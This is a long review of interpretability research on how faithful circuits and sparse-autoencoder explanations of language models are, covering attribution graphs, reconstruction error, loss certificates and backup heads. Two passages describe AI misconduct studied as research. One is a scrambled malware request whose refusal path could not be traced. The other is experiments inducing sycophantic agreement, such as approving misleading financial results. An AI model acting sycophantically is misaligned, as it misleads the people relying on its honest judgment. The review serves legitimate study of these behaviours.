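A circuit's score usually summarizes many prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, found that at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the judgment signal in 21 of 25 combinations of model and task. The recovery score is a median over prompts, so it can be close to 1 even if almost half of the prompts score much lower.

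In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which three published circuits fail worst. For each circuit, they formed a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. In one version of the test, the replacement prompts matched the originals as closely as in the earlier studies.

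| Circuit | Average KL divergence | Largest KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In one failure, Stephen and Jacob are at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model continues with "Stephen", but the circuit continues with "Jacob". Many of this circuit's worst cases involve a kiss or a necklace, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But basketballs also appear among the worst cases, and nobody had traced the extra parts. The Greater-Than circuit did better, and its first choice was a valid year even in its ten worst cases.

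When any replacement prompt could be paired with any original, the average for the Mary and John circuit rose to 5.15 and the maximum to 14.64. This test is harsher because the replacements come from sentences about other places and objects. Defenders of the test can reply that the proposed mechanism isn't supposed to depend on places or objects, so changing them shouldn't matter.

Some apparent failures on single prompts come from the scoring formula. Miller and colleagues had found prompts on which the Mary and John circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, and they took the wide spread as a sign that the circuit was faithful only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) explain the spread differently in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Faithfulness is a ratio whose denominator is the size of the full model's own behavior. If the model's behavior is 0.1 on some prompt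 and the circuit produces 1.1, the score is 1,100%, although the gap is only 1. If the model's behavior is 10 and the circuit produces 8, the score is much closer to 100%, at 80%, but the gap is twice as large. In their experiments, the extreme scores came mostly from prompts with a denominator near zero, and the gaps tended to be larger where the behavior was stronger.

This makes the earlier outliers much weaker evidence, but it doesn't do the same to the necklace example, because KL divergence has no such denominator and the circuit in that example named the wrong person.

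Wu and colleagues separate this kind of variance from two others. One is the difference between circuits found by repeating a search with new prompts from the same source. They reduced it with a new scoring method. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by its average slope, as if the activation changed at a constant rate between the two inputs. The new method weights the slope at each step by how much the activation actually changes in that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG and were similarly faithful.

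Wu and colleagues could not remove the other kind of variation, which appears when the wording changes. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Averaging over templates would merge the two groups into a single circuit. Models with mostly zero weights, like those of Gao and colleagues, also used different circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every way of phrasing the task.

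That conclusion is probably too strong. Most of the evidence here is about overlap, and Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with little overlap can carry out the same computation. The results also vary with the task. The study of grading models repeated its searches with paraphrased instructions, and the new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the labels in the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap.

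### How much of the output a small circuit recovers

A logit difference compares two words or groups of words, while a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this distribution a small part of the model can reproduce. They tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 short Wikipedia passages.

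Their method starts at the model's final output and works backwards. At each step it adds the available connection that makes the largest relative contribution to the component it feeds, until the subgraph reaches a chosen size. Zero ablation then removes all the other connections. To compare the result with the full model, Kervadec and colleagues used total variation distance:

δ = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

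Here P(v) is the full model's probability for token v, P̂(v) is the subgraph's, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no token has nonzero probability in both. In the invented Sydney example, it is 0.4 for circuit A and 0.1 for circuit B. Kervadec and colleagues preferred it to KL divergence, which has no upper limit and can be dominated by errors on very unlikely tokens.

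Subgraphs with less than 0.01% of the connections reproduced the distribution badly, but the error fell steeply as they grew to about 1%. At around 0.1%, a subgraph could recover the most likely token, and at 1% it recovered the tokens that make up the top 40 to 60% of the probability. Recovering much more took about ten times as many connections. In one 14-billion-parameter model, around 80% of the connections in the 0.1% subgraph were in the early and early-middle layers. Later additions came increasingly from the later layers and from attention heads, and refined the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

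Uncertain predictions tended to need larger subgraphs, although the correlation was modest, at 0.22 on average. Common words tended to need smaller ones. A circuit that works for an easy, confident prediction may therefore be too small for a harder one.

These percentages are upper limits, because the method ranks connections by size rather than causal effect, and a better search might find smaller subgraphs. Zero ablation may also inflate the percentages by disrupting the parts that remain. Even so, Kervadec and colleagues suggest 0.1% as a rough minimum for a basically faithful circuit. In a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer, a 100-token prompt involves about 5 million connections, so 0.1% would be about 5,000.

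The circuits in the grading study had at most 200 connections, and one had five. The two results are compatible because 200 connections can be enough to change a grade but far too few to produce the model's output. The grading study started from a run on an altered prompt and restored connections until the judgment returned, so everything the two prompts had in common was already in place. Kervadec and colleagues started with nothing in place and required the circuit to reproduce the whole prediction.

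## How much of the behavior passes through the reconstruction error

Kervadec and colleagues built their subgraphs from a model's own connections, so everything they kept was part of the model. But circuits made of learned features leave a reconstruction error. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained, this error was at most 15% of the variance, yet removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

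Variance measures how much an activation changes between inputs, which can differ from how much those changes affect the model's behavior. Imagine an activation made of two independent numbers. One depends on the topic of the conversation and is either 10 or −10. The other is 1 if the user's claim is false and −1 if it is true. If both values of each number are equally common, the variances are 100 and 1. An SAE that copies the first number and always replaces the second with 0 explains 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance. But it has deleted the only information that could lead the model to correct a user who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. An SAE with too few features would tend to learn to do this, since leaving out the topic adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out the truth of the claim.

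The losses in real models can be large. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites a 2024 result from OpenAI, whose researchers replaced GPT-4's original activations with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

### What the error contains

Another experiment from 2024 seemed to show that SAE errors are unusually harmful. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, report that this effect disappeared when follow-up work instead moved the activation along the difference between two real activations. A likely reason is that real activations hardly vary along most random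 directions, so later layers don't use those directions. SAE errors are therefore about as disruptive as activation changes of the same size caused by ordinary changes in input. This makes the errors less mysterious, but an explanation that omits them still leaves out something that affects the model's predictions.

Engels and colleagues first released their own study of the error in 2024. To estimate how much of it consists of features that the SAE had failed to learn, they tried to predict the error from the activation. They looked for a fixed matrix b that makes b·x as close as possible to the error ε(x) for every activation x. Suppose an activation is 3v₁ + 2v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular features and the SAE has learned only v₁. The error is 2v₂, and a matrix that keeps only the part of x along v₂ predicts it exactly, whatever the activities of the two features are. Other mistakes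 are not predictable in this way. If an SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its activity is below some threshold, the error rises with the activity up to the threshold and then drops to zero, which no fixed matrix can reproduce.

The experiments used SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations. The matrix predicted about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15 to 72% depending on the SAE. A similar linear formula for the error's squared length did better, explaining over 90% of the variation in many cases and 70 to 95% across most SAEs. You can tell from the length how badly the SAE will do on a token, but not what it will leave out. Small and large SAEs also had difficulty with largely the same tokens.

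Half of the error could thus come from features that the SAE lacks. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic, where researchers found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. A larger dictionary might include features for the rest.

The other half is harder to dismiss. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance left unexplained as the dictionary grows. The curve falls from about 31% with 16,000 features to 22% with a million, and levels off at 18.6%. The part that no matrix could predict stayed at around 12% of the variance at every size. If these trends continue, no dictionary of this kind will explain all the variance, however large it is.

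To test whether this nonlinear error affects the model's predictions, Engels and colleagues put the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back into the model separately. Both parts affected the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well than one trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. Using a slower, more careful method to choose the feature activations for each input barely reduced the nonlinear error. Predictions from the SAE features of earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so some of it may be information that the model already represented elsewhere.

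In August 2025, O'Neill and colleagues reported that, instead of enlarging the dictionary, they had trained SAEs for the same two Gemma models on only medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs of the same size. The remaining error was smaller, and less of it was linearly predictable, as you would expect if the SAEs had learned many of the missing features.

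Some of this improvement may come from the format of the data. The researchers put every example into the same layout, partly so that the SAEs would not need features for the structure of the text. A general-purpose SAE does not have this advantage. The researchers had not yet built circuits from the medical features, either. But the result suggests that a researcher who wants to locate one behavior should train the SAE on text where that behavior occurs. O'Neill and colleagues cite another study that found features for refusing requests in SAEs trained on chats but not in SAEs trained on general text.

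Someone who only wants to control a behavior can leave the nonlinear error in place without understanding it, as Assogba and colleagues did in their jailbreak defense. But anyone who claims that the behavior happens in a few features has to account for whatever the error contributes to it.

### How an attribution graph absorbs the error

The most detailed attempt at this accounting comes from Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model produces one next token on one prompt. The paper applied the method to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

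They started by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, but each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The approximation to the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here a(k) is the list of feature activities at layer k, nearly all zero, and D(k→ℓ) is a fixed matrix that converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

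Next, the researchers replaced all the MLPs with the transcoder and ran the model. This is a severe test because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can accumulate. In the small model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers used only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

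Half the time, then, the features alone would give the wrong token, and a graph of their interactions would explain an answer that the model never gave. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on each earlier one. They also record the numbers that the model uses to rescale its activations. They hold both fixed. Finally, they add an error node for every layer and token position, containing whatever the transcoder got wrong there:

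local MLP output = ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y

where y is the original MLP's output on this prompt. The local model now has exactly the same activations and the same output as the original.

This exact match is no evidence that the features are right, because the equation holds for any ŷ. If the original output is 7 and the transcoder gives 6, the error node is 1. If the transcoder has learned nothing and gives 0, the error node is 7 and the match is still exact. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

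The local model's output can differ from the original model's once someone changes an activation, because the error node keeps the value it had on the original prompt. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, but its transcoder has wrongly learned to add 1. On an input of 3, the MLP gives 6 and the transcoder gives 4, so the error node supplies the missing 2. If an experimenter raises the input to 4, the MLP gives 8, but the local model gives 5 + 2 = 7. Interventions like this can therefore reveal transcoder mistakes that the error node corrects for on the original prompt.

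When attention is held fixed, each feature influences later features in proportion to its activity, as with ordinary transcoders. The researchers draw each influence as an arrow, and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. Arrows start at the words of the prompt, active features or error nodes, and lead to other features or the output. No arrows lead into an error node, so an explanation can't be traced back past one.

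Some interventions on these graphs gave impressive results. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, so the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit became that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when by the same reasoning it should have given 92.

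Broader tests gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. They also made the same changes in the local model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but over several layers the differences grew considerably. With attention fixed, an intervention on one feature nearly always has the predicted direct effect on the next, so only effects further along the path really test the graph.

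The most troubling example for using these graphs in safety work is a request for malware with some of its letters scrambled, which Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. They think the transcoder probably did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text, as attackers' prompts often are.

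### Two scores for the role of the error

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. You can picture both using a random walk backwards from the output. At each node, you pick an incoming arrow with probability proportional to its strength and move to the node it came from. The walk ends when you reach a word of the prompt or an error node.

The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a word. In other words, it is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that passes only through features. The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come from error nodes, where nodes that the walk visits more often count for more. (It is unrelated to circuit completeness, the score for what remains after ablating a circuit.)

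Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the formulas. Let A(v,u) be the strength of the arrow from node u to node v. Dropping the signs and dividing by the total going into v gives the probability of each step:

Â(v,u) = |A(v,u)| / Σ |A(v,u′)|

where the sum runs over all nodes u′ with arrows into v. Adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

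B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

If t is the output, then

replacement score = Σ B(t,e), summed over the words e of the prompt

graph completeness score = Σ B(t,v) f(v) / Σ B(t,v), summed over the features and the output

Here f(v) is the share of v's input that comes from words and features, and the output itself has a weight of 1.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported results from a cross-layer transcoder they had trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. Its graphs for 100 prompts had average scores of 0.902 for graph completeness and 0.617 for replacement. So about 90% of the input to a typical node came from words and features, but only about 62% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

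The two figures are compatible because every step is another chance to hit an error node. If an explanation has five steps in a row, and each step is 90% free of error, the share that gets through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Real graphs have paths of many lengths, but the definitions imply an exact relation for any single graph:

1 − replacement score = (1 − graph completeness score) × L

where L is the average number of nodes the walk visits, counting the output but not the word or error node where it ends. For the averages from Qwen, 0.383 / 0.098 gives an L of roughly 3.9.

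The length of the paths can therefore matter more than the quality of each step. Ameisen and colleagues show this with two graphs for a prompt that ends with "available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The graph built with their cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had nearly the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. By the formula above, the average path visited about two nodes in the first graph and about three in the second.

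Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model may not take them. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, the separate transcoders showed a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to a few features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph is unfaithful if the model uses the chain. A transcoder's high replacement score could then come partly from skipping steps.

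Nor do the scores simply follow the quality of the reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues compared several ways of limiting how many features are active:

| Limit on active features | Active features per token | Variance unexplained (%) | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One budget shared by all layers | 360 | 27.1 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| The same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
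| A training penalty for extra active features | 452 | 32.2 | 0.589 | 0.897 |

The transcoder in the last row had the worst reconstruction but did better than the middle one on both scores. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which lets influence flow along more paths that bypass the error nodes.

Even the best transcoder leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. When every layer had the same number of features, over 40% of the variance was unexplained in layers 15 to 19, in the middle of the model, compared with under 4% in the last layer. Each doubling of the dictionary size reduced the unexplained variance by only about 11%, so halving it would take a dictionary about 76 times as large if that rate held.

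The scores ignore signs, so 0.617 measures how much influence passes through features, not the net effect of that influence or the share of the behavior that features explain. If the features in a graph push "yes" over "no" by 5 in one place and by −4 in another, and an error node contributes −2, then features carry 9 of the 11 units of influence, or 82%. On their own they favor "yes" by 1, but the error node brings the total to −1 and changes the answer to "no". Large error nodes can also cancel each other out and leave the answer unchanged.

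The scores also leave out how attention is computed, because the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Haiku can complete a sentence about "Aunt" with "Sally" because that name followed "Aunt" earlier in the text. Its graph shows that the earlier "Sally" influenced the output but not why the model attended to that token, and no error node represents this missing information.

These scores are also for full graphs, which contain thousands of features. With 360 active per token, a 20-token prompt involves about 7,200. People read a much smaller version, which Ameisen and colleagues score by counting every removed node as error. For a prompt about an invented acronym, graph completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. They chose not to score their published diagrams, which are smaller still, because those diagrams intentionally leave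 out necessary but "boring" parts.

### A certificate for average prediction loss

Ablation, attribution graphs and their scores describe only the prompts that researchers tried. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal wanted a guarantee that extends to new text from the same source. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (June 2026), they derived an upper limit on a model's average loss that depends on how well an SAE preserves the model's predictions.

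The loss on a text is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave each next token, so it is measured in bits and lower is better. One very bad prediction could make the loss very large, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. All losses then lie within a range of known width Δ, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B.

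Let M be the original model and S the same model with one layer's activation replaced by its SAE reconstruction. For any text, M's loss is at most S's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. Averaging over all texts gives

R(M) ≤ R(S) + ε

where R is the average loss and ε is the average difference, which they call the reconstruction-loss gap.

The second step limits which features the SAE may use. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal ran the SAE on a separate set of texts, keeping only the 64 strongest features at a time, and collected every feature that appeared into a pool. Let P be the "proxy", a version of S that can use only the features in the pool. If a new text needs no other features, P and S behave identically. If it does need others, their losses can differ by at most Δ. So if a share η of texts needs features outside the pool,

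R(S) ≤ R(P) + Δη

Putting the two steps together gives the certificate:

R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη

The model's average loss is at most the sum of the proxy's loss, the reconstruction-loss gap, and a penalty for texts that need features outside the pool. The researchers can't measure these averages over all possible text, so they estimate them from a sample and add a margin for sampling error so that the limit holds with 95% confidence.

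For layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the proxy's loss was 6.21 bits and the gap was 0.92 bits. Another 0.05 bits comes from the 0.29% of inputs that needed a feature outside the pool. The total is about 7.17 bits, or 7.92 with the margin for 10,000 samples. The model's actual loss was about 5.3 bits. The limit is well above the actual loss partly because it includes damage from the SAE twice, once in the proxy's higher loss and again in the gap.

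Testing the model directly would give a much tighter limit of 5.50 bits. The certificate is useful only because it goes through the SAE, so a low limit means the reconstruction preserves much of the model's predictive ability. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate informative if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all the tokens. This threshold is very lenient, but the limits for some layers were not below it.

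| Layer of Llama 3 8B | Proxy's loss (bits) | Reconstruction-loss gap (bits) | Limit with unlimited data (bits) | Same top token as the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 26.29 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.05 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 3.5 | 12.52 | 36.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 7.17 | 67.0 |

No amount of data would produce an informative certificate for layers 4 to 16. The certificate for layer 20 is informative, even though the reconstruction changes the model's top choice nearly two thirds of the time. At layer 30, the reconstruction still changes the top choice for a third of predictions. The reconstructions in the early layers were less accurate, and later layers amplified the errors. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 small, so this pattern does not hold for all models.

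The experiment probably makes the Llama SAEs look worse than they are. Their designers trained them to use 192 features at a time, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64, to match the other models they tested. With 128, they needed about a fifth as many samples to reach an informative certificate at layer 30.

The pool also contains far more than a few features. At layer 30, it held 130,700 of the dictionary's 131,072 features. When the researchers kept only those that had appeared at least 50 times in the calibration text, 86% of the dictionary remained, but 89% of inputs needed a feature outside the pool. The limit rose to 22.9 bits, too high to be informative, because the certificate assigns the worst case to every input with a missing feature. Yet the proxy's measured loss went from 6.2064 to 6.2065 bits, so removing thousands of rare features had almost no effect on average.

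That tiny change suggests that average prediction is largely preserved, but the features needed to explain a rare behavior may be among those that hardly affect the average. If an SAE lost the information behind a sycophantic answer in one text out of a thousand, and this raised the loss on that text by 5 bits, the average would rise by only 0.005 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certify only the average prediction loss on text like their sample, and make no claim about what individual features mean or whether they cause a particular behavior.

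## Redundancy and backup components

When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal removed thousands of rare features from a dictionary, the model's average loss barely changed. Perhaps those features did little on most text. But removing an important component can also make no difference if another component does the same thing.

Suppose either of two features, A and B, is enough to make a model agree that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and both are active on the prompt. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" is 4 if at least one is active and 0 if neither is. If a team finds A and ablates everything else, the logit difference is still 4, so A is sufficient. If the team ablates only A, the logit difference is also 4, because B is active. A team that found B first would have the same evidence for B.

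Features A and B form an OR gate. In an AND gate, A would have no effect without B. Alternatively, each feature could add 2 to the score regardless of the other.

| How A and B combine | Faithfulness of A alone | Circuit completeness of A alone |
|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 1 | 1 |
| AND gate | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Lower completeness scores are better, so A scores perfectly on completeness in the AND gate even though it can't produce any agreement by itself. The pair scores perfectly on both measures in all three cases, but a team won't test the pair unless it already suspects that B matters.

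### Searches that keep one of two inputs

Heimersheim and Nanda used toy circuits to show that patching in clean values finds the inputs to an OR gate, while patching in corrupted values finds the inputs to an AND gate. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for automated searches, most of which use corrupted values.

Some searches go through the model's connections and remove each one that makes little difference. If such a search tests A first, B is still active, so the output doesn't change and the search discards A. Removing B then makes the agreement disappear, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. Gradient-based methods can miss both features, because slightly reducing one has no effect while the other is fully active.

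Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input to the AND gates and additions, but only one input to each OR gate. A search for small, faithful circuits therefore favors dropping B. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness instead contains every input to the OR gates, but only one input to each AND gate.

Their remedy is to patch in both directions during the same search. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how models change after their initial training, proposes the same thing. In GPT-2 small, removing the resulting circuits damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size from ordinary searches. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the Mary and John task, patching in both directions reduced the number of connections on which two circuits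 differed by about 90 for a method that trains on/off switches, and by about 22 for one that removes connections one at a time. Arbitrary choices between OR inputs may therefore explain some of the variation that Mahale and Bayat Makou and colleagues found between circuits.

Chen and colleagues also labeled the connections. If only the search with clean values found a connection, they called it an OR input. Removing single OR inputs had little effect, but this only weakly supports the label, because the other search had passed over those connections for much the same reason. The sources of the connections are better evidence. In the Mary and John circuit, almost all the inputs to an OR gate came from heads with the same known function, while the inputs to an AND gate typically came from heads with different functions. You would expect this if the OR inputs were interchangeable.

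The new circuits were no more faithful than the old ones. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes the improvement hard to demonstrate. The result also confirms that measuring faithfulness can't detect a missing OR input.

### Sycophancy that eight directions can induce

In July 2026, Jain and colleagues reported results for sycophancy that resemble an OR gate. They wanted to know whether models have several kinds of sycophancy, so they studied Gemma-2-9B-it on 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager presenting misleading quarterly results as accurate and asking for a sign-off. The model responded to each situation as four characters. One agrees out of warmth, one agrees to win approval, one agrees to avoid conflict, and the fourth is balanced and honest.

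For each situation, the researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted its value under the honest character. This left the change due to the sycophantic character. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these changes varied most.

To test sufficiency, they ran the model as the honest character and added the average change for one kind of sycophancy at layer 18, keeping only the part that lay along the top eight directions. To test necessity, they ran the model as a sycophantic character, removed the top directions from the last token at one layer, and measured how far the prediction of the next token moved. They scaled the result as follows:

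necessity = (KL after removing the directions − KL after removing random directions) / (KL after zeroing the whole layer − KL after removing random directions)

A score of 1 would mean that removing the directions did as much damage as zeroing the layer, and a score of 0 would mean that it did no more damage than removing random directions.

| Kind of sycophancy | Share of the shift recovered by adding 8 directions | Highest necessity of 32 directions at any layer tested |
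|---|---|---|
| Seeking approval | 0.98 | 0.011 |
| Warmth | 0.86 | 0.063 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 | 0.044 |

Choosing the directions by independent component analysis instead raised the highest score only to 0.068. Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions summarize the sycophancy but are not a bottleneck for it, because the model represents it redundantly.

The two columns come from different layers and different numbers of directions, but the gap between them would remain if both matched. Removing 32 directions at layer 18, where adding eight worked well, gave necessity scores of at most 0.0025.

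The choice of a single token matters more, because the prompt still contains the description of the sycophantic character and the removal did not touch the activations at those earlier words. Attention heads in later layers could therefore retrieve that information and restore what the researchers had removed. This form of redundancy doesn't require a second sycophancy mechanism like feature B. The activation itself showed little sign of a second copy. After the researchers removed the top ten directions at layer 18, a classifier could identify the kind of sycophancy in 29 to 41% of cases, while guessing among the three kinds would give 33%.

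The scale may also understate the effects, because zeroing a whole layer destroys much more than sycophancy. Suppose zeroing the layer gives a KL divergence of 3, and removing random directions gives 0. A necessity of 0.06 then corresponds to a divergence of 0.18, roughly what you would get if the probability of the model's preferred word fell from 90% to 64% and a single other word gained the difference. That could be a considerable change in behavior. But the test covers only the first token of the reply, so it would miss any change in how sycophantic the rest was.

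The recovery figures are uneven too. For warmth and conflict avoidance, the standard deviations were about 2.3, far larger than the averages. Recovery for conflict avoidance also fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen. Only the result for approval-seeking is free of these problems.

Finally, principal components are not SAE features, since one component can mix many features, each of which can also lie partly along other components. The experiment shows that a few directions can induce sycophancy and that removing such directions at one point in the model doesn't stop it. It doesn't show whether removing a few SAE features at that point, or removing the directions at every token and layer, would stop it.

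### Backup heads and self-repair

In the OR gate, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. Components in real models often change what they do after others are ablated, and researchers first noticed this in the Mary and John circuit. Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated them in 2022, other heads, which they called backup name movers, increased their contribution, and the model still mostly got the name right.

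Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, leaving 89% of it, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. A researcher who only ablated the name movers would have thought them almost irrelevant.

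McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. When they ablated an entire attention layer, one later attention layer contributed more in their examples. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. These responses appeared even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had suggested that models learn backups because of dropout.

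The two responses can be equally hard to detect by ablation, as a toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows. An early component contributes x, a later one contributes f, and the output is x + f. Let x be 3. If the later component always cancels the earlier one, f is −3 and the output is 0. Ablating the early component makes both values 0, so the output is still 0. If the later component is instead a true backup, f is 0 while the early component works and 3 after it is ablated, so the output stays at 3.

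Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from selected tasks to ordinary text and ablated single heads in several families of models. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that logit:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

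Part of the effect came from the rescaling step just before the output, which can also make a pruned circuit look stronger than it was. Ablating a head tends to make the final activation smaller, so dividing by its size amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda express this for a head with no later components to respond to it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

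S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it. Suppose the original logit is 20, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 20 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.11. The 2% change in scale offsets nearly four fifths of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has taken over its function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because the percentages are so unstable.

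Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to individual neurons in the late MLPs. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7, their net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by just 0.3, and the other 0.7 looks like repair. They call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it on a given prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

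The backup name movers also copy names in the intact model when it reads ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the task is done. If so, ablating the first head would remove the signal, and a later head would do the task instead. They regard this as speculative, and some types of head do not seem to have a replacement. They think self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

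### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, October 2026) argues that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation only weakens their opposition. The paper turns the anti-erasure idea into a law that can be tested at intermediate ablation strengths.

Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that supported the correct verdict. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement removed between 52.7 and 56.6% of the margin by which the model favored the correct verdict. This swap reverses the core's signal, which is a stronger intervention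 than deleting it. If the loss is proportional to the change, deleting the signal would remove only a little over a quarter of the margin.

Ahmad and colleagues place every such intervention on one scale. If an experimenter sets a core neuron to the value v,

dose = 2(m − v) / Δ

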